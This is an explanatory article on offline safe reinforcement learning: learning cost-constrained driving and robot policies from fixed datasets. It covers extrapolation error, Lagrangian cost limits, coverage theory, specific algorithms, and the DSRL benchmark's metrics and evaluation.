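# Generalisation in Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning: Learning Safe Policies from Incomplete Data

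## What is offline safe reinforcement learning, and what can a dataset leave out?

Offline safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision-making rule from a fixed set of recorded experience. The rule should earn as much reward as possible while keeping a separate measure of harm under a limit. The field combines two older ones. Safe reinforcement learning adds the limit on harm to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Offline reinforcement learning replaces the trial and error with recorded data. Typical applications are robots, self-driving cars and industrial control.

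A car's driving program might be learned entirely from logs of earlier drives. Those logs could include thousands of drives over the same hill, but none in which a lorry was stopped just beyond the crest.

The car's *state* consists of its speed and position, the shape of the road and the vehicles that its sensors detect. At each step the car takes an *action*, which is some amount of steering, throttle or brake, and then enters a new state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The designer assigns each step a *reward*, a number that measures what the car should achieve, such as progress towards its destination. Each step also has a *cost*, a number that measures harm and is never negative. For example, the cost could be 1 for each step in which the car touches something or leaves its lane, and 0 otherwise. One complete drive is an *episode*,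 and its sequence of states, actions, rewards and costs is a *trajectory*, written τ. The sum of an episode's rewards is its reward return, R(τ), and the sum of its costs is its cost return, C(τ).

A *constrained Markov decision process* puts these pieces together. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function and a cost function. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Altman, which, according to its publisher Routledge, treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Safe reinforcement learning adds a cost limit, κ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state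 the resulting problem in its usual form:

maximise E[R(τ)] over all policies π, subject to E[C(τ)] ≤ κ

Here E stands for the average over all the drives the policy would produce. A designer could instead subtract cost from reward and maximise the difference, but that requires a fixed weight for collisions caused relative to minutes saved. Many algorithms do use such a weight internally, but they adjust it during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the cost limit and lowering it when the policy is below the limit.

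### Safe on average, or safe in every state

Because the limit applies to an average, it may not distinguish frequent minor violations from rare severe ones. Suppose κ = 1. One policy clips a lane marking for a single step on every drive. Another completes ninety-nine drives without any violation, but on the hundredth it hits the lorry and scrapes along the barrier for 100 steps. Both have an expected cost return of 1, so both count as safe.

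In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) call the average limit a soft constraint and consider it unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. They prefer a hard constraint, under which no state along any trajectory may violate the safety condition. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) also object that a cumulative limit bounds the total of violations but does not address violations at individual states. In *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Zhang (2026) write the stricter requirement as C(π) = 0, where C(π) is the policy's expected cost. Since no step has a negative cost, the average can be zero only if violations have probability zero.

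Mathematically, the hard constraint is the average limit with κ set to zero, but in practice it is a different problem. Zheng and colleagues point out that a learned estimate of future cost contains errors and will rarely be exactly zero, so requiring exactly zero would rule out almost every policy. The hard constraint also has no solution in states from which no policy can avoid a violation, such as a car at full speed thirty metres from the lorry.

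There are also intermediate requirements. Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations. One caps the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, another requires the total cost to stay under the limit on practically every drive, and a third sets a limit for each time step, which can change during the drive as a posted speed limit does. They also point out that the chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. If every unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 0.01 therefore keeps the chance of any violation to at most 1 per cent. A limit of 40, which Liu and colleagues used when tuning algorithms, does not restrict that chance. Most of the literature nevertheless limits the average cost, so "safe" in its results usually means safe on average.

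### Why learn from records, and at what price

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the algorithm observes the results and updates the policy, and the updated policy acts again. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that collecting data this way is dangerous in driving and healthcare. Adding a cost function does not remove the danger, because an algorithm that learns costs by trial has to take dangerous actions, such as swerving at speed, to learn their costs. Keswani and colleagues write that exploration "inherently risks violating constraints", and Liu and colleagues consider it unfeasible to try unknown actions on real roads. Levine and colleagues say that treating patients with a half-trained policy would be out of the question, whereas records of past treatment already exist.

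Offline training replaces the loop with a static dataset. Each entry records a state, the action taken there, the state that followed, the reward and the cost. Whatever produced the entries is called the *behaviour policy*, though it is often a mixture. For example, the self-driving company Waymo built one of its public datasets from the logs of both human and automated drivers. Learning from a dataset endangers nobody, so only the finished policy has to be safe.

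An offline learner cannot try an action to see what follows. Levine and colleagues describe two resulting problems. The first is that the algorithm cannot explore, so if the dataset has no examples of a good outcome, it may have no way to discover one. They set this problem aside by assuming adequate data, and add in a footnote that they know of no non-trivial conditions on a dataset that would guarantee a near-optimal policy. The second, subtler problem is answering what they call counterfactual queries, such as "what if the car had braked here?" A policy that only copies the logged driving will do about as well as that driving. To do better, it has to act differently somewhere, and the dataset has no recorded outcome for that different action.

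Extra logging is of limited help because difficult and unusual scenarios are rare. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, searched 6,391,012 miles of recent Waymo driving for them. Automatic criteria selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1 per cent, and human reviewers kept 30 per cent of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03 per cent of the total. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) attributes the safety problem of self-driving cars to this scarcity, combined with the enormous number of ways a driving scene can vary, and finds similar trouble in medical diagnosis and aerospace. Neither source proves that a given dataset will lack any particular hazard, but both suggest that gaps like the missing lorry are ordinary.

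### Four things a dataset can lack

A dataset can lack actions even in states it covers well. Just below the crest, every driver in the logs either held their speed or eased off a little, so the data don't show what happens when a driver brakes hard there or steers onto the verge. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines an out-of-distribution action as one that the behaviour policy does not take in a state that the dataset does contain. A *critic*, the learned function that estimates future reward or cost from a state and an action, still produces an estimate for hard braking, but that estimate may be badly wrong. Training makes the problem worse because it moves the policy towards the actions with the highest estimated value, which favours any action whose value the critic has overestimated. The missing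 actions may also be the ones needed in an emergency. Xu and colleagues remark that a car might reasonably go partly off the road to avoid one.

A dataset can also leave out whole states, such as the lorry beyond the crest. Mao and colleagues define an out-of-distribution state as one that the dataset does not contain. Such states become a problem when the trained policy can reach them, which can happen in three ways. The policy may take an unrecorded action that leads somewhere new, the system may get there by chance through an unusual starting point or an unlikely turn of events, or an outside disturbance such as wind or human interference may push it there. The lorry arrives by chance, and the car can meet it without having done anything unusual. Since training adjusts the policy only at recorded states, the policy's behaviour in front of the lorry results from what it learned in other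 states.

Mao and colleagues use the term out-of-distribution action only for states recorded in the dataset. The term doesn't apply in front of the lorry, because the dataset records no actions there. But the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar states is less clear than the definition suggests, because sensor readings vary continuously and no two moments on the road match exactly. If a network was trained on stopped lorries on straight roads, whether a stopped lorry behind a crest counts as new depends on what the network treats as similar.

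One unfamiliar state also tends to lead to another. Levine and colleagues illustrate this with a result about imitation, under the generous assumption that every recorded state is labelled with the best action. If the policy errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If the learner could collect labelled states from its own drives, the bound would grow only as Hε. For 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring constant factors. The first bound is larger because a policy that strays outside the data may stay there and keep making mistakes until the drive ends.

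Cost limits can create another kind of gap. The logs don't record a limit. Whoever deploys the car chooses it, and in the formulation of *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) it can be any number from zero upwards. Suppose that an operator trains a policy under a limit of 20 and a regulator later insists on 5. Only the limit has changed, but the dataset may lack drives that have a cost return of 5 or less and also reach their destination in reasonable time. All but one of the methods that Liu and colleagues implemented need training from scratch for each new limit. The exception, the Constrained Decision Transformer, takes a target cost as an input, so its user can change the target without further training. The paper that introduced it, *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), distinguishes interpolation to targets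 within the range of costs in the data from extrapolation to targets above the highest recorded cost.

Finally, the data may come from a different environment from the one where the policy will be used. For example, the operator may send the car from a dry, flat city to a mountain town in winter, or load it with an extra half-tonne. *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) describes such differences by a *context*, which is fixed at the start of an episode and can change the starting states, the rewards and how the world responds to actions. The policy trains in one set of contexts and is then tested in others *zero-shot*, with no further training. Waymo's dataset allows a limited version of this test, since some of its cities appear only in the test portion.

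A change of environment can make existing entries in a dataset out of date, whereas missing actions, states or low-cost drives leave the remaining entries true. Suppose an entry records that the car braked forty metres from a junction and stopped in time. On ice, the same braking would no longer stop it in time. If the car's sensors do not register the ice, it cannot tell from its input that the entry no longer applies.

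A new environment can be treated as a set of new states. Weltevrede and colleagues count the context as part of the state, so every moment on ice is a state that the dry-road logs lack. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) instead distinguishes new states within one environment from environments that differ from those used in training. This distinction is useful in practice because a policy that reaches an unfamiliar state on a familiar road may be able to return to familiar states, while on an icy road there may be none to return to.

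### What DSRL means by generalisation

Liu and colleagues built DSRL, the field's standard collection of 38 datasets, and proposed four criteria for judging algorithms, in order of importance. The first is *safety compliance*, which means the policy must not violate its constraints. The second is *reward-seeking*, because a driving policy can comply perfectly by never moving the car. The third is *generalisation*, and the fourth is *outlier sensitivity*, which concerns misleading records, such as a reckless drive that happened to end with a high reward and a low cost. They treat the first two as fundamental requirements and the other two as "more advanced attributes".

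That ranking is better suited to a benchmark than to real driving. A policy that hits the lorry has failed on safety compliance because it did not generalise. The two criteria are separate only as long as the test drives resemble the logs.

According to Liu and colleagues, a generalisable algorithm can learn from sub-optimal data and is robust to unseen samples on deployment. They add that the criterion measures adaptability to "previously unseen training conditions and requirements". They use this criterion because no one can collect a dataset that covers every scenario.

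That reason supports robustness to unseen samples, but it has little to do with sub-optimal data, meaning records of behaviour that is unsafe, over-cautious or otherwise worse than the policy sought. Logs produced entirely by reckless drivers could cover every road and every hazard, and the algorithm would still have to learn a careful policy from them. Logs from excellent drivers may contain no examples of a stopped lorry. An algorithm could succeed with either dataset and fail with the other.

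Adaptability to unseen requirements is a separate property, and the wording doesn't specify whether the algorithm or the policy has to adapt. An algorithm adapts to a new cost limit if rerunning it can produce a good policy for that limit, whereas a policy adapts only if it obeys the new limit without retraining. An operator whose regulator has just changed the rules would have to retrain in the first case but not in the second. "Training conditions" is even vaguer. It could refer to a smaller or more one-sided dataset or, more loosely, to a new environment, but Liu and colleagues list environmental change and safe adaptation to new environments among the field's open problems.

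The literature supports treating these abilities separately. Kirk and colleagues describe generalisation as a class of problems and warn that "improving generalisation in some settings could harm generalisation in others", though they argue this by analogy with a known theorem and do not demonstrate it. Mao and colleagues provide more concrete evidence. They found that earlier methods for steering a policy back from unfamiliar states needed a separate component to deal with unfamiliar actions. Their own method handles both with one mechanism, but a method that handles one does not automatically handle the other.

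Offline algorithms commonly practise *pessimism*, which means deliberately assuming low reward where data are thin. Weltevrede and colleagues proved that a policy can transfer perfectly to new environments that share a symmetry with the training ones, such as rotated copies of the same task. This holds however strong the pessimism is, provided that the pessimistic estimates respect the symmetry and still rank the best actions clearly first. Earlier work had linked too much pessimism to poor generalisation to unrecorded actions, and some researchers concluded that it should be as mild as possible, but that advice does not always carry over to new environments.

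## Why is missing data a particular problem for safety?

An offline algorithm cannot try out an action, so it cannot detect that its estimate for that action is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the resulting asymmetry, in which exploration can make online learning unsafe, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot verify its extrapolations.

### How a wrong estimate spreads

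A critic's estimates are totals over the rest of the drive, and the dataset does not contain those totals for the policy in training, because someone else was driving. Most algorithms therefore train the critic one step at a time by *bootstrapping*, which means using the critic's own estimate for the next state as part of the training target for the present one. For a cost critic Q and a recorded step that had cost c and led to state s′, the target is

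c + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here π(s′) is the action the current policy would take in the next state. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant costs count for less than immediate ones.

The critic's target combines the recorded cost c with the critic's estimate for the next state s′ and the policy's action there, π(s′), which the dataset may have no record of. Suppose the logs show a car holding its speed just below the crest, at a cost of 0. In the next state, the policy in training would steer onto the verge, which no logged driver did. The true future cost of that action is 5, but the critic's estimate is 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the target for the recorded step is 0.495 when it should be 4.95. Training fits the critic to that target, so its estimate for a well-recorded action becomes too low by about 4.5. That estimate then becomes part of the target for the step before, and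 the error spreads to earlier steps. Discounting removes only 1 per cent of the error per step, so about 90 per cent is left ten steps earlier.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. Missing data is its most obvious cause, but they describe two others that can arise even where data exists. First, a small number of records may misrepresent how often each outcome follows an action. Second, training gives the most weight to the most common state-action pairs in the dataset, so the critic may be least accurate on the pairs that the new policy would visit most.

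They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a standard algorithm called DDPG. In one test, two copies of the algorithm trained side by side on identical data, but only one copy chose the actions that produced the data. The other copy did much worse in every trial. The problem persisted with a large, deliberately varied dataset. It also persisted with a million steps recorded from an expert. The learner's critic overrated actions the expert had not taken, so the learner soon moved to those actions and failed to learn the task.

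In ordinary reinforcement learning, such optimism about unfamiliar actions can even help. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a policy that overrates an action will try it, and the new data will correct the estimate. But when a cost critic underestimates an action's cost, the correction might come from a collision. Offline training avoids the collision but collects no new data to correct the estimate, so the estimate is first tested when the finished policy is on the road.

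### From a small slip to an unfamiliar state

Even a policy trained on accurate estimates makes small errors when it acts, and these change which states it meets. Suppose the car drifts ten centimetres to the left of the logged drivers' line. The dataset has fewer records of that position, so the next steering correction is a little less accurate and the car drifts further. By the time a wheel reaches the verge, no record resembles the situation. The bound by Levine and colleagues describes this process for imitation learning, where mistakes can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

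Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, prove a comparable bound for cost. They measure the difference between the trained policy and the behaviour policy by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If the divergence is at most ε in every state, in either direction, the trained policy's expected cost exceeds the behaviour policy's by at most

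c_max √(2ε) / (1 − γ)²

where c_max is the highest cost of a single step. (The full bound has one more term, which vanishes when the two policies coincide.) With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, a divergence of one in a million allows 14 units of extra cost. A divergence of one in ten thousand allows 141, which is more than the highest discounted cost possible, 100, so the bound no longer rules anything out. This is a worst case, and most policies would do better. The bound also starts from the behaviour policy's own cost, so staying close to reckless drivers gives no assurance of safety.

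### Why a limit is less forgiving than a ranking

An algorithm uses reward estimates to choose between policies, so an error that is the same for every policy does not affect its choice. If a critic overestimates every policy's reward return by 50, a policy worth 200 appears to be worth 250 and one worth 180 appears to be worth 230, and the algorithm still chooses the better policy. However, extrapolation errors usually differ between policies, which can reverse their ranking.

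Even a constant error in the cost estimate can do harm, because the algorithm compares the estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit κ is 10 and the critic underestimates every cost return by 3, the critic still ranks the policies correctly from safest to most dangerous, but every policy with a true cost between 10 and 13 passes as safe. According to Guo and colleagues, errors in the reward critic do not matter as long as the actions keep their order, whereas an underestimated cost can produce an unsafe policy.

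In many algorithms the damage comes through the *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which is the adjustable weight on cost. The policy is trained to maximise R(π) − λ(C(π) − κ), where R(π) and C(π) are its expected reward and cost returns. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − κ))

Here Ĉ is the estimated cost return and η is a small step size. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the weight from becoming negative, because a negative weight would reward harm.

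Suppose the cost limit κ is 10 and the policy's true cost return is 12, so it is unsafe, but the estimate is 9. With η = 0.1, each update changes the penalty weight λ by 0.1 × (9 − 10) = −0.1. If λ starts at 0.5, it reaches 0 after five updates. The algorithm then maximises reward alone, and the policy may become even more dangerous. With the correct estimate, each update would have added 0.2, and λ would have reached 1.5. If the error stays at 3, λ begins to rise again only when the estimate passes 10, which happens when the true cost passes 13, so the algorithm enforces a limit of 13 instead of the intended 10.

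The opposite error, overestimating the cost, makes the policy over-cautious. If the true cost is 8 and the estimate is 11, each update raises λ by 0.1 although the policy is already safe. The policy gives up reward until its estimated cost is 10 and its true cost is 7. If the critic overestimates by more than 10, even a parked car appears to break the limit, so λ grows indefinitely and reward ends up having almost no effect on the policy. The update treats both errors the same way, although for a car overestimation wastes time and underestimation causes collisions.

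*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) calls bias in the cost critic "doubly important" because the critic both guides the policy and sets the multiplier λ. It therefore updates λ from the real cost of each training episode. An offline algorithm has no training episodes, so *COptiDICE* (2022) has to update its multiplier from a cost estimated on the dataset. Because any estimate from finite data contains error, *COptiDICE* can use an upper bound on the cost instead, which is a form of pessimism.

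### Why cost estimates tend to be too low

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) explains why errors in cost estimates lead to danger more often than to over-caution. A policy that is over its cost limit moves towards the actions with the lowest estimated cost, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is, on average, too low. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is independently either 8 or 12 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 12 only when both are, which happens one time in four, so its average is 9 even though neither estimate is biased on its own. Bootstrapping then carries this underestimate back to earlier states.

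To check this, Gao and colleagues compared the critics' estimates in two established algorithms with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes. The critics consistently underestimated cost in several environments, even though both algorithms were learning online and receiving new data throughout. Guo and colleagues make the same argument for offline learning, where the same bias towards low estimates exists but no new data arrive to counter it.

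### Measuring what the data cover

How bad these errors can get depends on how closely the data match the policy. Theorists measure the match by *concentrability*. Let μ^π(s, a) be the share of its steps in which policy π takes action a in state s, with later steps discounted, and let μ_D(s, a) be the corresponding share in the process that generated the data. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define the concentrability coefficient as the largest ratio between the two:

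C^π = max over all (s, a) of μ^π(s, a) / μ_D(s, a)

Suppose a policy brakes hard below the crest in 2 per cent of its steps, and the logged drivers did so in 0.01 per cent of theirs. The ratio is 200, and the coefficient is also 200 if no other state and action has a higher ratio. A policy that drives exactly as the logged drivers did has a coefficient of 1. If a policy steers onto the verge once in ten thousand steps and the logged drivers would never do so, the ratio is 0.0001 divided by 0, which is infinite. A guarantee that depends on the coefficient then guarantees nothing about that policy, however rarely it uses the verge.

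A dataset can have a low coefficient without containing an example of every hazard. If a lorry stops beyond the crest on one drive in a million, the logged drivers were as likely to meet it as the new policy is, so the ratio can be close to 1 even though no lorry appears in the logs. This is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee accuracy only as the dataset grows. They also bound only the average cost, and such a rare event adds little to it.

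*Full coverage* means that the coefficient has a finite bound for every policy the algorithm might consider. *Partial coverage* requires a finite bound for only one policy, usually the best one that obeys the limit. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, describe full coverage as a convenient but strong assumption. It is especially awkward for safety because the candidate policies include reckless ones, so someone would have to record the drives onto the verge and into the barrier that offline learning is meant to avoid.

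### What the theory guarantees

Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove one of the main results under full coverage. Their algorithm alternates between policy and multiplier as above, but with a blunter update: the multiplier goes to its maximum if the estimated cost is over the limit and to zero otherwise. With high probability the result is within about ε of the best possible reward and exceeds the cost limit by no more than about ε. The number of records required grows in proportion to

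C² / ((1 − γ)⁴ φ² ε²)

apart from logarithmic terms. Here C is a gentler version of the concentrability coefficient that averages the squared ratio over the data. Halving the permitted error takes four times the data. Lengthening the horizon tenfold, from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99, takes ten thousand times the data.

φ comes from *Slater's condition*, which requires that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit. A tighter limit leaves less room below it. Cost cannot be negative, so a limit of zero leaves no room, and the main guarantee does not extend to this hard constraint. Hong and colleagues have a weaker result that does not need Slater's condition, but the amount of data it requires grows as 1/ε⁴. They also show that running the algorithm with a slightly stricter limit can remove the small excess over the real limit.

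The family of functions from which the algorithm chooses its critics must also include the true reward and cost values of every candidate policy, and a related family must include the correct ratios for the best policy. Nobody can check either condition for a neural network on a real task. Hong and colleagues tested a practical version of the algorithm on simulated robots, and on four tasks its average cost was more than twice the limit.

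Their proof also confirms the difference between ranking policies and checking one against a limit. Improving the policy requires only the differences in cost between policies, which one critic supplies. Updating the multiplier requires the current policy's cost itself, because the update depends on whether that cost is above or below the limit. Hong and colleagues estimate this cost separately, and that estimate is why they have to assume full coverage.

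A year later, Hong and Tewari reduced the requirement to partial coverage for *linear* problems, in which the rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all weighted sums of a known list of d features, such as speed and distance to the next vehicle. Their algorithm forms a weighted average of the features in the recorded entries and calculates the cost from that average when it sets the multiplier, so it does not have to evaluate each policy it passes through. The amount of data required still grows with the square of the best policy's coefficient and with d³. If the learned policy must meet the limit exactly rather than nearly, the data must cover two policies. The result is hard to apply mainly because few real tasks come with a known list of features that makes the problem linear.

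### Intermediate policies and PDOCRL

Ko and colleagues extended partial coverage to more general critics with an algorithm called PDOCRL. They start from a problem with *intermediate policies*, the ones an algorithm produces before its final one. The dataset may cover the best safe policy well but contain nothing like the policy at the thousandth update. A conventional algorithm still has to estimate that policy's cost to decide whether to raise or lower λ. If the estimate is wrong, λ moves the wrong way, and the next policy may lie even further from the data. The algorithm may therefore never reach the best safe policy, even though the data covers it well.

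PDOCRL reweights the records instead of evaluating these policies. It learns a weight for each recorded state and action, meant to represent how much more or less often the policy sought would visit it than it appears in the data. The multiplier then depends on the weighted average of the recorded costs. For example, suppose 20 of 100 recorded steps had a cost of 1 and the rest had none, for an average cost of 0.2. Lowering the weight of those 20 steps from 1 to 0.5 and raising the others to 1.125 keeps the average weight at 1 and reduces the estimated cost to 0.1.

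Without a further condition, the algorithm could give every costly step a weight of zero. The condition requires the weighted visits to be consistent with the behaviour of a real policy, so if every route to the destination crosses the hill, steps on the hill must receive some weight. The method still uses a critic to enforce this condition during training, but the multiplier does not depend on the critic's estimate of the current policy's cost.

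Earlier methods of this kind learned the weights first and then derived a policy from them. Ko and colleagues prove that the second step can fail with finite data, even in a problem with two states and two actions. PDOCRL therefore trains the policy alongside the weights. In their experiments, the full method had an average cost of 0.30 times the limit, compared with 1.96 times for a version that derived the policy in a separate step.

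The guarantee bounds both the shortfall in reward and the excess over the limit by roughly C*/√n, where n is the number of records and C* is a known bound on the best policy's coefficient. If C* is 200 instead of 2, the same accuracy requires ten thousand times as many records. PDOCRL relaxes the requirement on the data, but it still needs Slater's condition and a critic family that includes the true values of every candidate policy. Ko and colleagues show that with a more limited family, the algorithm can get stuck on a suboptimal policy.

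On eight simulated robot tasks, PDOCRL was the only method tested whose average cost stayed under the limit every time. It gave up reward to do this, scoring 0.03, 0.00 and −0.26 on three of the tasks, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest reference returns for each task. A robot that hardly attempts its task can easily stay safe, so those three results are weak evidence that the method controls cost well.

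### Choosing the penalty from a short list

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that Lagrangian methods tend either to oscillate or to learn policies with almost no reward, and attribute this partly to repeated estimates of each policy's cost. Their method, O3SRL, avoids a separate cost estimate. It restricts the multiplier λ to a few fixed values, five between 0 and 5 in the main experiments, and treats the choice among them as a *multi-armed bandit*, the standard problem of choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs.

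In each round, O3SRL draws one value of λ and replaces every recorded reward r with r − λ(c − κ′), where c is the recorded cost and κ′ is the cost limit spread over the steps of an episode. It then runs ten training steps of an ordinary offline algorithm on the altered data and roughly scores the policy. Values of λ that give low scores become more likely in later rounds. These are the values that penalise cost heavily when the policy is over the limit, and lightly when it is under.

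This removes one source of error, but the score is still an estimate, so a critic that underestimates cost will make heavy penalties look less necessary than they are. The theoretical error bound for O3SRL includes the error of the offline algorithm it uses, which depends on data coverage. A fixed list does at least keep λ from growing without limit, and repeated random draws prevent one bad estimate from permanently removing the penalty.

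Chemingui and colleagues tested O3SRL on the same eight tasks with a strict cost limit of 5. Of the nine methods compared, only O3SRL kept its average cost under the limit on every task, while COptiDICE and another method with a learned multiplier each exceeded it on seven. O3SRL's rewards ranged from 0.25 to 0.96, and on seven tasks it used less than a quarter of the permitted cost. It could probably have earned more reward on several tasks without becoming unsafe.

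The exception was DroneRun, in which a simulated drone must fly fast between two boundaries. The average cost there was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18 across three training runs. Because costs cannot be negative, this average and spread are possible only if two of the trained policies caused almost no violations and the third incurred about 2.04 times the permitted cost.

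## How does the standard benchmark test generalisation?

DroneRun is one of the 38 tasks in DSRL, the field's standard benchmark. Earlier collections for offline learning, such as D4RL, contain rewards but no separate safety cost. Liu and colleagues released DSRL with the software packages FSRL, which trains the policies that generate the data, and OSRL, which implements the main offline algorithms. An algorithm trains on one dataset, and its policy then runs in the simulator that the data came from.

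According to its paper, the benchmark "primarily centers on" safety compliance and reward-seeking, the first two of its four criteria. It approaches generalisation by testing each algorithm under several cost limits and by supplying filters that remove or alter part of a dataset before training.

### Where the data come from

Liu and colleagues produced the data by trial and error in simulators, where collisions are harmless. They trained policies with seven online safe reinforcement learning algorithms and gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training, so the recorded behaviour ranges from careful to reckless. They also forced the policies to keep some randomness in their actions, because a policy that settles too early on one way of acting may not adapt when the limit changes. For the driving tasks, they controlled the recorded car with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard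 model of how drivers follow the car ahead, and varied how aggressively it drove.

They then merged the trajectories for each task and thinned out those with nearly the same total cost and total reward. After this *density filter*, about 75,000 trajectories remained, between 651 and 5,728 per task.

| Simulator | Tasks | Trajectories | Maximum steps per episode | Cost limits in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
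| SafetyGymnasium | 21 | 51,709 | 500 to 1,000 | 20, 40, 80 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 8 | 14,498 | 100 to 500 | 10, 20, 40 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10, 20, 40 |

In sixteen of the SafetyGymnasium tasks, a simple robot or a car must reach a goal, press buttons, push an object or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. In the other five, a simulated creature such as an ant or a swimmer must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. In BulletSafetyGym, a ball, car, drone or ant either runs or circles. MetaDrive is a driving simulator in which collisions, leaving the road and speeding incur a cost. Its nine tasks combine three levels of road difficulty with three densities of traffic.

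A fleet operator's logs would differ from DSRL's data, part of which comes from policies trained to earn a high reward within a limit, which is what an offline algorithm is supposed to produce. Liu and colleagues also aimed to keep enough varied trajectories to solve each task. An algorithm trained on an unfiltered dataset therefore mainly has to tell good behaviour from bad and reproduce the good. Learning without examples of good behaviour is harder, and the filters can create this problem by removing those examples.

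### Reading a cost-reward plot

A *cost-reward plot* shows each trajectory in a dataset as a dot, with total cost on the horizontal axis and total reward on the vertical axis. Suppose the logs contain a slow drive with cost 0 and reward 120, a brisk drive with cost 4 and reward 180, and a reckless drive with cost 35 and reward 230. Their dots rise from left to right. A cost limit κ is a vertical line on the plot, and trajectories to the right of it exceed the limit. With κ = 10, the slow and brisk drives comply and the reckless drive does not.

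The upper edge of the cloud of dots is the *reward frontier*, the highest reward recorded at each cost. If it rises towards the right, the dataset contains trajectories that earn more reward by being less safe. Liu and colleagues call these "tempting but risky opportunities" for an offline algorithm.

The frontier rises clearly in BulletSafetyGym and in the speed-limit tasks, where chance has little influence. It does not rise clearly in many of the goal, button and pushing tasks, because each episode begins from a random arrangement. A robot that happens to start with a clear path to its goal can earn a high reward at no cost, even under a careless policy. That episode then appears at the upper left of the plot, where the best policies would be expected. An algorithm that imitates such episodes may be copying behaviour that succeeded only by luck. Liu and colleagues point out that the trade-off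 between reward and cost reappears when each policy's results are averaged over many episodes.

The plot does not show where a drive went. Two drives with a cost of 4 and a reward of 180 appear at the same point, even if one crossed the hill and the other stayed in the valley. If the density filter keeps only the valley drive, the hill may disappear from the dataset while the plot looks the same. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded trajectories may not have been redundant. A well-filled plot is therefore not evidence that the dataset has the coverage the concentrability theorems require.

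### Normalised reward and normalised cost

Rewards and costs have different scales in different tasks, so DSRL converts both before comparing algorithms. If a policy π has an average reward return R_π and an average cost return C_π, its two scores are:

normalised reward = (R_π − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C_π + ε) / (κ + ε)

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest reward returns recorded for the task. They do not change when a filter removes trajectories, so scores from full and filtered datasets are on the same scale. ε is positive when κ is zero, to prevent division by zero, and is zero otherwise.

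Suppose the recorded reward returns for a task run from 100 to 300. A policy that averages 250 has a normalised reward of 0.75. The score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, because a policy can do better or worse than anything in the data. One algorithm scored 1.05 on one speed-limit task, and two algorithms scored −1.01 on another. Some papers calculate the score differently. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward return by the maximum alone, which would give the policy averaging 250 a score of 0.83, so its normalised rewards are not directly comparable with DSRL's.

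A normalised cost of 1 means that the policy's average cost return equals the limit, and a higher value counts as unsafe. An average cost return of 12 gives a normalised cost of 1.2 under a limit of 10, 0.6 under 20 and 0.3 under 40. With κ = 0, any cost would push the score above 1. The DSRL comparison uses only non-zero limits, so its scores do not measure compliance with the hard constraint.

### Three limits, usually three policies

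Earlier studies tested each algorithm under a single cost limit. Liu and colleagues use a low, a middle and a high limit for each task, and call the procedure *constraint variation evaluation*. A low limit is harder to learn from, because few recorded trajectories stay within it and many high-reward ones exceed it.

For each limit, they train an algorithm three times with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training. They test the final policy from each run for 20 episodes. The published score for a task is the average over all 3 × 3 × 20 = 180 episodes, so it can be below 1 even if the policies for the strictest limit are unsafe.

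Every algorithm except the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) must be retrained for each limit, so the benchmark tests a different policy at each one. Good scores at all three limits would show that such an algorithm can be retrained successfully, but not that any of its policies can obey a limit it was not trained for. One baseline imitates the whole dataset and ignores the limit, so changing the limit changes only the number by which its cost is divided.

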